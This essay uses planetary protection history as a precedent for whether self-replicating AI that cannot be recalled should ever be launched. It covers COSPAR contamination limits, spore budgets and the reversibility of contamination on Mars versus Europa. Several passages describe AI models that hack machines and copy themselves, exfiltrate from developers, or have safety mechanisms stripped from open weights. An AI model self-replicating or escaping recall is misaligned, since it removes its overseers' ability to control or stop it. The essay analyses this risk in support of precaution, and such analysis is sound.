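# Planetary Protection as a Precedent for Launching Self-Replicating AI That Cannot Be Recalled

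## The argument from planetary protection to self-replicating AI

Planetary protection is the set of rules and practices that limit the transfer of life between Earth and other worlds. Its rationale is that contaminating a planet may be irreversible, while postponing it keeps the choice open. A space agency that sterilises a lander loses only some money and time if it later learns that nothing from Earth could have grown at the landing site. But if it skips sterilisation and later finds Earth microbes spreading through the planet's groundwater, it may be unable to remove them.

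In February 1958, before any probe had left for another planet, the US National Academy of Sciences passed a resolution, quoted in the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), urging researchers to plan their first missions so that they would not "make impossible forever after" critical experiments. In 1964 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international scientific body that sets planetary protection guidelines, warned that contaminating Mars might "prevent for all time an unequivocal result" in the search for life there.

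Some AI systems can now spread by copying themselves too. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research (2026) showed that models anyone can download could break into vulnerable computers and set up working copies of themselves, which then did the same to other machines. Do the reasons for restricting spacecraft also apply to someone who wants to release such a system with no way to recall it?

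No published work appears to make the whole comparison. Its parts are in separate literatures: space law and astrobiology, the debate over self-replicating space probes, research on losing control of AI, and the theory of irreversible decisions.

### What the space rules restrain

Forward contamination is the carrying of Earth organisms to another world. (Back contamination is the arrival of alien organisms on Earth.) The National Research Council cites experiments in orbit in which about 25 per cent of spores of *Bacillus subtilis*, a common bacterium, survived one year in space when shielded from the Sun's ultraviolet light, and 1 per cent survived six years. A flight to Mars usually takes less than a year. Even in a tightly controlled clean room, a spacecraft carries roughly a thousand spores per square metre of surface, so the Council thought it virtually certain that living microbes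 would reach Mars unless agencies took special measures.

A microbe that reaches another world changes little if it lies dormant in a dry instrument box. The greater danger is replication, the making of working copies, because a microbe that finds warmth and water can start a population. In its current policy, COSPAR (2026) assumes that Earth microbes can multiply only above −28°C and above a water activity of 0.5, a measure of how much of the water in a material is available to living things (pure water scores 1). COSPAR rates the odds of such growth as extremely low, because most of the places a spacecraft can reach are hostile to all known life, but it allows that less hostile pockets may exist.

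The law behind the guidelines is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967. Article IX requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds when exploring them, and to avoid harming Earth's environment with material from space (United Nations, 2002). A state that has reason to think its plans could interfere harmfully with other states' exploration must consult them before going ahead. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space.

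The treaty does not define "harmful contamination". The National Research Council discusses two unofficial legal readings, one requiring states to preserve the environment of other worlds and one requiring them not to spoil each other's experiments. COSPAR, whose policy is not legally binding, leans towards the second reading. Its stated aims are to avoid compromising the study of life's origins and to protect Earth from returning spacecraft. Some scientists want broader protection. Brent Sherwood of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory argues in NASA's *Putting the Ethics into Planetary Protection* (2018) that the biosphere of another world "may not be ours to mess up", whatever the effect on research.

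This restraint has always been partial, and its founders meant it to end. Agencies still land spacecraft on Mars, but they first clean them until the chance of contamination is small. One long-standing guideline sets that chance at less than 1 in 10,000 for missions that look for life. The committee that preceded COSPAR wrote in 1959 that the need for sterilisation was "only temporary", and COSPAR today sets a period of protection of 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years from the start of this century for icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa. A total ban on launching self-replicating AI would therefore go further than planetary protection does.

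### Four kinds of release

A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself, whether a microbe, a machine or a program. Self-replicating AI is an AI system that can set up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) divides such a copy into the model's weights, the application code around them, and the software environment in which both run. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

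Such a system can get into the world in several ways, and they differ in who decides what.

Someone may deliberately run a self-copying AI on the internet. Most writing on loss of control concerns systems that escape their developers' control, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the case where people choose to release a highly autonomous system. "Launch" here means such a deliberate release.

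A developer may instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The files do nothing by themselves, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a stranger can strip out the safety mechanisms, build the model into an autonomous agent with access to tools, and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. The developer can no longer monitor, update or withdraw that copy. Although the developer chooses to publish the model, someone else may decide to turn it into a replicator, or it may become one without anyone deciding that it should. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore emphasizes the choice of release channel, which can range from access for selected researchers to full publication, with intermediate stages that let developers observe what happens.

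A third possibility is to send self-copying machines into space. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on self-replicating machines in the late 1940s, and researchers interested in alien civilisations later applied the idea to probes. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) says such a mission would need engines able to reach about one per cent of the speed of light and an AI system able to copy itself from the materials found around most stars. Nobody has built such a probe. Launching one would also mean launching an AI, because, as Hein and Baxter (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, a spacecraft that far away has to run itself. The nearest stars are roughly four light years away, so an order to stop would take about four years to reach a probe there. Planetary protection hardly covers this case. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*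 (2023) noted that COSPAR's policies had no specific requirements for interstellar missions.

Finally, a system may escape by accident. It may copy itself out of its developer's computers, or thieves may take the weights, a danger that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Nobody decides to launch anything in these cases, so security and containment help, but advice about whether to launch does not.

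The question of whether to launch something that cannot be recalled therefore mainly concerns self-copying AI that someone runs on purpose and self-copying machines that someone sends into space. In both cases a person or an institution could choose to wait. Planetary protection is an awkward precedent for these cases because forward contamination is accidental, with microbes carried unintentionally on a mission that has some other purpose. Deliberate launch is closer to directed panspermia, the sending of living organisms to other worlds so that they take hold there. *A Longtermist Case for Directed Panspermia* lists irreversibility among the common objections to that practice.

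The care taken to keep stray spores off spacecraft gives some reason to take even more care with a replicator that someone releases on purpose. But the spores benefit nobody, and an agency can scrub them off and still fly the mission. People who launch a replicator expect to gain something from it, and when the replicator is the payload, removing it means giving up the project.

### The argument in premises

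Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The release cannot be undone.
2. Replication turns a small start into a large effect.
3. The harm is uncertain and may be very great.
4. Waiting keeps the choice open at modest cost.

Therefore, do not launch until more is known.

This argument applies the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for restraint against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Such rules try to address what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may write useless regulations and officials who wait for proof may let serious harm occur. Irreversibility is supposed to settle the matter in favour of acting early, because a government can repeal a needless rule but cannot undo irreversible harm.

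The conclusion also depends on what follows the word "until", and writers differ on this. COSPAR's 1964 resolution protected Mars until scientists had finished the search for life there. According to the headline of Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, there should be a way to turn the machines off before anyone builds them. Caleb, a philosopher and AI governance researcher who wrote *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), sets a moral condition: people should not begin "effectively irreversible" space colonisation, including with self-copying probes, until someone has demonstrated robust constraints against suffering. A working off switch would meet the headline's condition but not Caleb's, since a machine that its makers can stop may still do great harm before they choose to stop it.

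**Irreversibility.** Recall means stopping or removing every working copy after release, or all but a harmless remainder. It fails if copies survive in a refuge, a place out of reach from which they can spread again. "Irreversible" can strictly mean impossible to undo or, in a weaker sense, possible to undo only with extreme harm or expense. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on this distinction. The distinction also changes the argument, because in the weaker sense the harm and expense of undoing a launch can be weighed against its benefits.

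The strict sense looks close to right for published weights. Bengio and colleagues write that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that determined people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. With a hosted model, by contrast, the company can send a fix to every user at once. A self-copying AI needs more than a stored file, though. It also needs processors, electricity and usually a network connection, all of which people own and can switch off. The comparison with microbes is most open to doubt over whether people could switch these off everywhere and in time.

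Suppose that each copy of a self-replicating AI makes another copy every day. After thirty days, one copy has become 2³⁰ copies, about a billion. Starting with a hundred copies reaches that number only about a week sooner, so launching in small numbers offers little protection once growth has begun. Similarly, a recall that removes 99 per cent of the copies gains about a week if the remaining 1 per cent can keep growing, so even a nearly complete recall may achieve only a delay.

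Real growth stops when resources run out. Microbes need warmth and water, which the surface of Mars seems to lack almost entirely. AI copies need computers powerful enough to run them. The internet connects a vast number of machines, but most could not run a large model, and the owners of those that could may notice one running. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats adaptation as a component of autonomous replication, alongside exfiltration, the escape from the developer's systems. An AI that could escape but not adapt to conditions outside would resemble the dormant spore in the instrument box.

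**Harm.** The two cases involve different kinds of harm. COSPAR chiefly guards against a specific loss to science, in which a future scientist finds a microbe on Mars and cannot tell whether it came from Earth. That loss would be grave, but it would leave people on Earth otherwise unharmed. The feared harms of a self-copying AI fall on people and range from clogged computer systems to a permanent loss of human control. They are larger but much vaguer, and there is less agreement about what exactly would go wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe.

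The option value of waiting is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The case for waiting is simple for Mars, since the planet will still be there in fifty years and missions continue in the meantime. With AI, delay may mean giving up benefits. Open weights allow private use, independent research and access for people whom large companies serve badly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* counts these as real gains, though it argues against publishing the most capable systems. It is less obvious what anyone would gain from a self-replicating AI that cannot be recalled. If the gain is small, little would be lost by waiting.

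Waiting also preserves the choice only if everyone waits. Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can We Save Mars From Ourselves?* that a single selfish actor could ruin the chance of finding Martian life "forever". Very few actors can reach Mars, and each answers to a government under the Outer Space Treaty, but far more people can download and run an AI model.

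## How planetary protection limits contamination

For planetary protection, scientists from the spacefaring countries agreed through COSPAR on the chance of contamination they would accept, then divided it among countries and missions. Each mission is allowed a small share of that risk, and its engineers have to show that they stay within it.

### From early warnings to a shared limit

Scientists in the United States and elsewhere warned about contamination shortly before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, according to *When biospheres collide*, a history of NASA's planetary protection programmes (Meltzer, 2011). An international committee called CETEX then published warnings in *Science* and *Nature* in 1958 and 1959.

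*Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, a chapter of the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars*, reports the numerical limits on contamination risk that COSPAR set in 1964. A spacecraft meant to land or enter the atmosphere had to have a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism. An unsterilised spacecraft meant only to fly past or orbit could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident. Engineers could apply the landing limit without knowing anything about Mars, because it covered only what the spacecraft carried.

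In 1969 COSPAR redefined its main limit as a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 that spacecraft would contaminate a planet during the "period of biological exploration", when scientists expected to search that planet for life. Contamination meant that Earth microbes arrived and then reproduced. The limit covered all missions by all countries, and each spacefaring nation received a fraction of it.

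To divide the total allowed risk of contamination, planners had to guess how many missions would share it. In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters, with 1,200 biological experiments in all. If those 90 missions shared a risk of 1 in 1,000 equally, each would be allowed a risk of about 1 in 90,000. A 1967 study projected 64 flights to Mars by 2000.

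### Calculating one mission's risk

To check a mission against its share, planners start with the number of organisms aboard and multiply it by the chance of getting through each step between the launch pad and a growing population on Mars. Sagan and Coleman worked out an early exact version of this calculation. The National Academies describe a simpler one, which holds as long as the result is small:

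P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

P_c is the chance of contamination. N₀ is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction that remains afterwards. P_S is the chance that an organism survives the flight and arrival, P_I is the chance that the spacecraft hits the surface, P_R is the chance that the organism gets out of the spacecraft, and P_g is the chance that it grows. Some versions split these factors further, for instance by separating the chance that a released organism reaches a habitable place from the chance that it grows there.

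Take an invented lander that carries 300,000 spores after cleaning. One spore in 100 survives the journey. One survivor in 1,000 gets out of the lander and reaches a habitable place, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of growing. The chance of contamination is then

300,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. If the mission's share is 1 in 100,000, it uses less than a third of that share and may fly.

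Now suppose that the chance of growth is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The same spacecraft would then have a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing contamination, thirty times the mission's share. To meet the limit, the engineers would have to cut the number of spores from 300,000 to 10,000. About three living spores reach a habitable place on either assumption, so the original estimate is within the limit only because of the assumption that those three will almost certainly fail to grow.

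A hundredfold error in any other factor would change the result just as much, but planners know more about the other factors. Technicians can count spores, and engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 even provided evidence about survival. In her foreword to Meltzer's history, Catharine Conley recalls that many of the animals in her laboratory's experiment on board survived when the shuttle broke up on re-entry.

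The National Academies wrote that there was "little scientific basis" for any estimate of the chance of growth on Mars. Estimates published between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as a factor of ten billion. The invented lander stays within its share only if the chance of growth is below about 3 in a million, so estimates that far apart could support either decision. In 1978, after NASA's two Viking landers sent back measurements from Mars, a National Research Council committee proposed values from below 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million, depending on the region. Those values were also subjective and remained disputed.

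This calculation does not transfer well to the deliberate launch of a replicator. The Mars budget works because Earth microbes will probably fail to grow there, but a self-copying AI or probe is designed to multiply. Its probability of growth, P_g, would be close to 1, so almost any launch would exceed a limit on the chance of spread. A risk budget for such launches would have to limit the chance that the copies do serious harm, which may be even harder to estimate than the chance that bacteria grow on Mars.

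### Viking and the move to counting spores

The Viking landers, which NASA launched in the mid-1970s, carried instruments to look for life, so any microbes from Earth could have ruined the experiment. Technicians cleaned the components and assembled the landers in clean rooms. At that stage, NASA allowed each lander up to 300 spores per square metre and 300,000 across all its surfaces. It then used dry heat to kill most of the remaining spores.

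Engineers describe a heat treatment by the time it takes, at a given temperature, to kill nine-tenths of the spores. Four of these periods cut 300,000 spores to 30. The rules did not require anyone to count the survivors, because their number could be calculated from the known effect of the heat. A cover called a bioshield protected the sterilised lander from new microbes.

Heat can damage electronics and some other materials, so engineers often treat parts separately before assembly. According to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew-language article *Towards Crewed Missions* (2026), NASA wiped the Perseverance rover's surfaces with alcohol, heated suitable parts to 110–200°C and treated some components with hydrogen peroxide vapour.

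Meanwhile the dispute over growth had discredited the calculation. In 1982 NASA proposed that COSPAR replace it with categories based on the type of mission and its destination, and COSPAR adopted them in 1984. A 1992 National Research Council report endorsed the change and described the potential for contaminating Mars as "difficult, if not impossible" to estimate.

The 1992 report also concluded that the chance of Earth organisms growing on Mars was too small to matter. It still called for clean spacecraft, because microbes left by one mission could cause false readings on another's instruments. It therefore recommended that landers without life-detection instruments be as clean as the Viking landers were before heat sterilization, and that landers with them be as clean as Viking was afterwards. COSPAR accepted this, and in 2002 it added stricter rules for "special regions", the parts of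 Mars where Earth organisms would be likely to multiply or where Martian life might exist.

Spore limits gave engineers something they could check before launch, but the chance that microbes would grow at the destination remained unknown. As the National Academies point out, a fixed level of cleanliness keeps the risk below a given limit only if the chance of growth is below some value, so anyone who sets the level is implicitly estimating that chance. The spore count is also a rough proxy for the number of microbes present. Technicians heat a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes and count what grows on a laboratory medium in 72 hours. Such methods can miss as many as 99 per cent of the microbes in a population.

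### Protecting knowledge and protecting life

Planetary protection can aim to protect research or alien life itself, and Meltzer gives both as reasons for restraint. The same precautions often serve both aims, but which contamination matters and when the duty ends depend on the aim.

Dead material from Earth can mislead the search for life on Mars, since an instrument may mistake its organic chemicals for traces of Martian life. COSPAR therefore asks Mars missions to list every organic material they carry if the total amount of that material exceeds one kilogram. Someone who wanted only to protect Martian organisms would worry far more about living microbes, which could compete with those organisms.

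The rules for Mars orbiters mainly protect the scientific study of Mars. An orbiter does not have to meet the spore limits if its chance of hitting Mars is at most 1 per cent in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5 per cent in the next 30. The guideline does not limit the chance of impact after those 50 years, although a microbe that arrived in year 60 could harm any Martian life as much as one that arrived in year 10.

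NASA's 1967 policy had a similar limit. It restricted carrying Earth life to a planet until scientists had determined whether life existed there and had explored its character. Under that wording, the restriction would have ended once scientists had found and studied Martian organisms, which is when anyone who valued those organisms for their own sake would most want to protect them.

COSPAR once set the period of biological exploration at twenty years, from 1968 to 1988. The current 50-year period for Mars restarts with each launch, so a spacecraft launched in 2026 falls under the rules until 2076. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Office of Planetary Protection Update*, a presentation by NASA's planetary protection office, state that the period for the Moon "is over" because Earth organisms cannot multiply on the lunar surface. NASA no longer asks for reports on the biological cleanliness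 of Moon missions, but it still asks for records of organic material from some landings.

A time limit suits a rule meant to let scientists finish searching for life. It would suit self-replicating AI less well, because the concern is harm to people, and waiting fifty years would not by itself make a release safer.

### COSPAR's current categories

COSPAR's 2026 policy sorts missions into five categories. How far governments can enforce its guidelines, especially on private missions, is a separate matter.

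| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Missions to bodies of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | Documentation and control of the flight path |
| II | Missions to bodies of interest where harmful contamination is only a remote possibility, such as Venus, the Moon and comets | Documentation, with a list of organic materials for some Moon landings |
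| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Clean-room assembly and a limit on the chance of impact or contamination |
| IV | Landers on Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Clean-room assembly and limits on spores or on the chance of contamination |
| V | Missions that bring samples back to Earth | Containment or sterilisation of samples from worlds that might harbour life |

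A Mars lander that does not look for living organisms may carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. The limit rises to 500,000 when the count includes spores between joined parts and inside materials. A lander that looks for living organisms may carry only 30 surface spores. Its builders may instead sterilise only the parts that collect and analyse samples, and keep those parts clean. Similar rules apply to missions to special regions.

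For icy worlds, COSPAR instead limits the probability of contamination. The chance that a living Earth organism from a mission reaches any place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years must be below 1 in 10,000. Some mission teams can show that such contamination is very unlikely even without sterilisation. For example, one analysis found that material from a crash on Jupiter's moon Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to sink to ice that warm.

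COSPAR is much stricter about samples that return to Earth from worlds that might harbour life, and it calls protecting Earth the highest priority in exploring Mars. The policy forbids a destructive impact on return. If scientists find a "non-terrestrial replicating entity" in a sample, the sample should stay in containment unless they can sterilise it effectively. If the container may have failed in space and sterilisation is impossible, the spacecraft should not return to Earth.

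COSPAR accepts a few hundred thousand spores on an outgoing lander, where the main concern is future research on Mars. For a returning sample, which might carry a replicator that could harm people and other life on Earth, COSPAR requires containment and is willing to abandon the mission. A self-copying AI released on the internet would be more like the returning sample than the lander, since any harm would fall on Earth.

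### A return to probability in 2026

The calculation that COSPAR set aside in 1984 is now coming back, partly because spore limits fit crewed missions badly. Astronauts' bodies constantly produce microbes and cannot be sterilised. NASA calls crews "biogenerators" and rates their contamination threat as orders of magnitude greater than that of robots. Under COSPAR's policy, agencies should not relax planetary protection goals for human missions, but COSPAR concedes that a crew on the surface cannot do everything inside closed systems.

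In March 2026, Benardini and colleagues called the present rules insufficient for robotic missions with more than 1,500 square metres of surface. A spacecraft of that size with the permitted average of 300 spores per square metre would carry 450,000 surface spores, 50% more than the total limit allows.

Pressure for more flexible rules had been building for some years. A National Academies committee identified criteria for loosening spore limits on robotic missions to certain places on Mars, according to the Academies' *Report Identifies New Approach for Some NASA Missions to Prevent Contaminating Mars*. Its co-chair, Amanda Hendrix, spoke of a "more permissive approach" in some cases, as quoted in Universe Today's *How to Prevent our Spacecraft From Contaminating Mars*. COSPAR's 2024 revision then put more weight on showing that a mission meets its objectives and less on prescribed procedures,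 according to NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024).

In September 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to move from "prescriptive bioburden rules" towards models of how contamination happens. The directive (reproduced in Cowing, 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*) sets a baseline limit of 1 in 10,000 on each mission's chance of contamination. Missions that look for life keep their existing requirements. Isaacman asked for recommendations by December 2026 covering every world that NASA explores.

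On 29 September, COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a similar option for Mars, as Cowing (2026) reported in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*. The proposal, which still needed approval from COSPAR's Bureau, would let a mission either follow the existing rules or use its own model to show that its chance of contaminating Mars within 50 years is at most 1 in 10,000.

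The 1964 limit was far stricter than the new baseline, which Isaacman's directive calls a "return to the original" limit. The 1964 limit applied to the chance that a lander carried any living organism, while the new one applies to the chance that an organism survives and multiplies on another world. The hypothetical lander with 300,000 spores would break the 1964 limit, but its contamination risk of 3 in a million would easily meet the new one.

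A per-mission limit lets the total risk grow with the number of flights, whereas the shared limit of 1969 capped the total. Ten missions that each carried the full permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 would together reach the 1 in 1,000 that COSPAR once set for all countries combined. Sagan and Coleman's ninety missions would reach about 9 in 1,000. A per-release limit for self-replicating AI would have the same weakness, because the total risk would grow with the number of releases even if every developer stayed within the limit.

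The new limit also depends on the factor that earlier planners could not reliably estimate. In August, NASA (2026) set up an outside team called M-FORCE, whose tasks include reassessing the chances that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars. Cowing (2026) reports in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* that the team had met by late October and would give its findings to Isaacman before NASA published them. Sixty years of measurements should narrow the old range of estimates, but nobody has yet tested whether an Earth microbe can grow in Martian soil on Mars.

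One view is that these changes move planetary protection from precaution to cost-benefit analysis. Isaacman's directive supports this view to some extent, since it says NASA wants to "explore faster" and that future thresholds should reflect the agency's goals as well as the science. Cost has also entered the debate. According to Blizovsky, the European Space Agency estimated in April 2026 that protection takes up to about 5 per cent of the cost of its Rosalind Franklin rover mission and took less than 1 per cent for an orbiter. These are modest shares for keeping the search for life reliable, but they do not show that every existing requirement is worth its cost.

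The limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of contamination applies however valuable the mission is, whereas under cost-benefit analysis a valuable enough mission could justify a high risk. The directive also includes wording about reducing the threshold further, which would make the limit stricter if taken literally. The older rules took practicality into account too, since according to the directive, COSPAR chose its figure in the 1960s because of what dry-heat sterilisation could then achieve.

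The spore limits apply whatever a mission's engineers believe about life on Mars. The probabilistic option instead lets a team justify carrying more microbes by assuming a lower chance of growth, so protection will depend on how carefully outsiders check the team's assumptions.

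## Can contamination of another world be undone?

Earth microbes are unlikely to multiply on the surface of Mars, so people could probably remove them, though at high cost. People probably could not remove them from the ocean that seems to lie beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. The argument's first premise, that a release cannot be undone, is therefore stronger for Europa than for Mars.

### McKay's reversible exploration

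In 2009 Christopher McKay, a planetary scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed that COSPAR require all exploration of Mars to be "biologically reversible". Missions could carry some microbes to Mars, but only in ways that let people remove them later. To make this possible, McKay writes in *Mars Astrobiology and Planetary Protection* (2021), agencies would track every landing site and piece of debris, plan to use ultraviolet light to sterilise on Mars, and rigorously sterilise anything that drills below the surface.

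The proposal relies on conditions on the Martian surface. The thin atmosphere lets through most of the Sun's ultraviolet light, which McKay expects to kill an exposed microbe within minutes. A microbe inside a spacecraft or in permanent shadow may survive, but without liquid water it stays dormant. In a 2003 talk reported in The Space Review's *Cleaning up after Martian exploration*, he said that, ultraviolet light aside, "Mars has the perfect conditions for storing organisms". Cosmic rays would kill the dormant microbes, but that could take hundreds of thousands of years.

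If the microbes do not multiply, waiting does not make the clean-up harder. McKay calls the difficulty of the clean-up "linear not exponential", meaning that ten landers leave about ten times as much to clean up as one. NASA's Phoenix lander took roughly 100,000 microorganisms to Mars in 2008. If all of them stayed dormant, no more than that remain today, but if they had doubled every year there would be about 26 billion. McKay also says that exploration can be reversible in Antarctica but not in Australia, presumably because few organisms brought to the Antarctic ice can spread there, whereas imported rabbits overran Australia.

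To clean up a site, people or robots would collect the hardware and expose the contaminated soil to sunlight. Even a crash buries debris at most a few metres deep. In 2003 McKay estimated that cleaning up could cost three to four times as much as the exploration, or less if engineers planned for it from the start. Nobody has retrieved a lander from Mars, so the estimate is untested.

McKay wants contamination of Mars to remain reversible because of what scientists might find there. If Mars never had life, there is none to protect. If Martian life shares an ancestor with life on Earth, because meteorites carried microbes between the planets, he sees little cause for concern. But life may have begun separately on Mars, which he calls a "second genesis". He thinks people might owe such life moral consideration even if it consisted only of microbes. They might decide to warm Mars to help it flourish.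 Warming could also revive any dormant microbes from Earth, so people would need to remove those first.

### How well Earth microbes survive on Mars

Recent experiments mostly support McKay's claim about ultraviolet light, although the hardiest microbes take longer to die. *Survival of NASA-cleanroom microbial isolates under simulated space and Martian conditions* (Chander, Burr and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 strains of fungi from the facilities where NASA assembled its Mars 2020 mission. Five minutes of simulated Martian sunlight killed nine of them. In one strain of *Aspergillus calidoustus*, about one spore in a thousand survived 24 hours of it. When the researchers combined the light with Martian air and −60°C cold, 24 hours killed every spore. Some spores survived the cold and the air without the light.

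The same strain could also survive the earlier stages of a mission. More than 40 per cent of its spores survived six months of radiation similar to that of deep-space flight. Some survived two hours of dry heat at 125°C, near the top of the range NASA recommends for sterilising spacecraft.

Shielding is a problem for any clean-up that relies on sunlight. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* (Schuerger, Schwendner and colleagues, 2026) reports that ultraviolet light, vacuum and solar heating can inactivate microbes on the outside of an orbiting spacecraft within a few Martian days. The light does not reach microbes inside the spacecraft. According to the review *Radiation-Resistant Microbes*, clumps of cells also survive vacuum and radiation far better than single cells, partly because the outer layers shield the inner ones.

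A microbe that survives on Mars may still be unable to grow there. *Ultrastructure of Serratia liquefaciens Grown at 7 mbar Under Simulated Martian Conditions* reports that some bacteria can grow at Martian air pressure but that fungi apparently cannot, so the fungus *A. calidoustus* might last a long time on Mars without ever spreading. *Addition of anaerobic electron acceptors to solid media did not enhance growth* reports that researchers have found about 30 species of bacteria that grow at such pressures. Most came from permafrost and Arctic or alpine sites, and they grew at 0°C, which is far warmer than Mars usually is. So low pressure alone would not stop every Earth microbe, but these experiments do not show that any could grow in Martian soil.

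Clean-up would become much harder if a shielded microbe reached warmer, wetter ground. A drill could carry it down to an aquifer, or explorers could bring it to a base in a cave, out of reach of the ultraviolet light. In 2003 McKay said that people could reverse their exploration of Mars "no matter how extensive" it was. In his 2009 proposal he was more cautious and accepted that contamination in a cave would persist.

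### Crewed missions

In *The overprotection of Mars?* (2013), the astrobiologist Alberto Fairén argues that Earth bacteria will reach Mars as soon as a person steps onto it, because nobody can sterilise an astronaut. He asks whether complicated cleaning rules are worth having for the couple of decades before then. McKay agrees that a crewed base would release microbes, but he thinks contamination from a base on open ground could still be reversed if its drills were sterile.

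A base would be much harder to clean up than a lander, because its heated, damp living space would give microbes somewhere to grow. Removing them all would require closing the base. Exploration could therefore be reversed only while people were willing to leave, and the residents of a large settlement might refuse.

Fairén and McKay both want a more thorough search for life before crews arrive. In an article summarised by SpaceNews, Fairén and his co-authors propose 10 to 20 years of exploration, including missions to special regions, where Earth microbes might grow, even if the spacecraft were less clean than the rules now require. McKay proposes that robots first test the landing site for life.

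### Why Europa is harder

The exposed surfaces of Mars and Europa are both deadly to microbes, because of ultraviolet light on Mars and intense radiation near Jupiter on Europa. But the two worlds differ at almost every step between a microbe's arrival and its removal. On Mars, microbes mostly stay in or near the spacecraft that brought them. On Europa, a crash could bury debris deep enough in the ice to shield it from radiation, according to the National Academies' *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa*, a chapter of a 2000 report.

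The microbe must then reach liquid water. On Mars it might need a drill, but on Europa the movement of the ice might carry it down. How easily depends partly on the ice's thickness. Centauri Dreams' *Europa* (2011) describes models in which the ice is anywhere from a few kilometres to more than 30 kilometres thick, and reports the planetary scientist Richard Greenberg's argument that it is thin and that it cracks and melts through.

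An Earth microbe that can grow in Europa's ocean could spread through all of it, whereas Mars has no global ocean to connect its wet places. Sunlight cannot sterilise water under kilometres of ice, and there is no known way to find every Earth microbe in the ocean. Anything strong enough to sterilise the whole ocean would probably kill any native life too.

Whether a microbe from Earth could grow in Europa's ocean is a matter of judgement. A minority of the committee that wrote the 2000 report thought the chance was "indistinguishable from zero", because no organism on Earth has had to adapt to Europa's combination of extremes. The majority assumed a one-in-a-million chance in its sample calculation. At that figure, limiting the risk of contamination to 1 in 10,000 would allow an average of 100 living microbes per mission to reach the ocean.

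NASA applied a much stricter definition of contamination to Europa Clipper, a spacecraft it launched towards Jupiter in 2024. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) counts even one living microbe in liquid water as contamination. Under this definition, the same limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about a millionth as many microbes to reach the ocean. The strict definition makes sense if growth could never be reversed, but if the minority was right, the microbes would never spread and there would be little to reverse.

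### Comparing contamination with natural exchange

In *Infecting Other Worlds* (American Scientist, 2001), Greenberg and his colleague Randall Tufts proposed a different standard. They objected that the existing approach protected alien life only until scientists had studied it. They also called its numerical limit arbitrary, and reported that members of the Europa committee had described their own limit as a compromise between subjective judgements. A ban on all interference would avoid these problems but might prevent exploration of the most interesting worlds.

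Large impacts throw rocks off planets, and some of those rocks land on other worlds, perhaps with living microbes inside. Under Greenberg and Tufts's "natural contamination standard", exploration does no harm as long as people are substantially less likely than nature to infect another world.

This standard gives very different results for Mars and Europa. Worth, Sigurdsson and House (2013), in *Seeding Life on the Moons of the Outer Planets via Lithopanspermia*, simulated the paths of rocks thrown into space and found that about 0.2 per cent of those from Earth hit Mars within ten million years. They also estimated that impacts in the past 3.5 billion years have thrown off about 300 million Earth rocks that could have protected microbes on the way. These figures imply that several hundred thousand such rocks reached Mars, an average of one every several thousand years. Worth and colleagues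 also cite an earlier estimate that about ten in every 600 million rocks from Earth would hit Europa or Saturn's moon Titan. At that rate, only about five of the 300 million rocks would have reached the two moons combined.

A standard based on such a low rate might rule out exploring the icy moons altogether, according to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012). Greenberg and Tufts had anticipated this problem but argued that microbes from Florida or southern California, where most planetary spacecraft are built and launched, might be just as unlikely to survive the trip and multiply on Europa.

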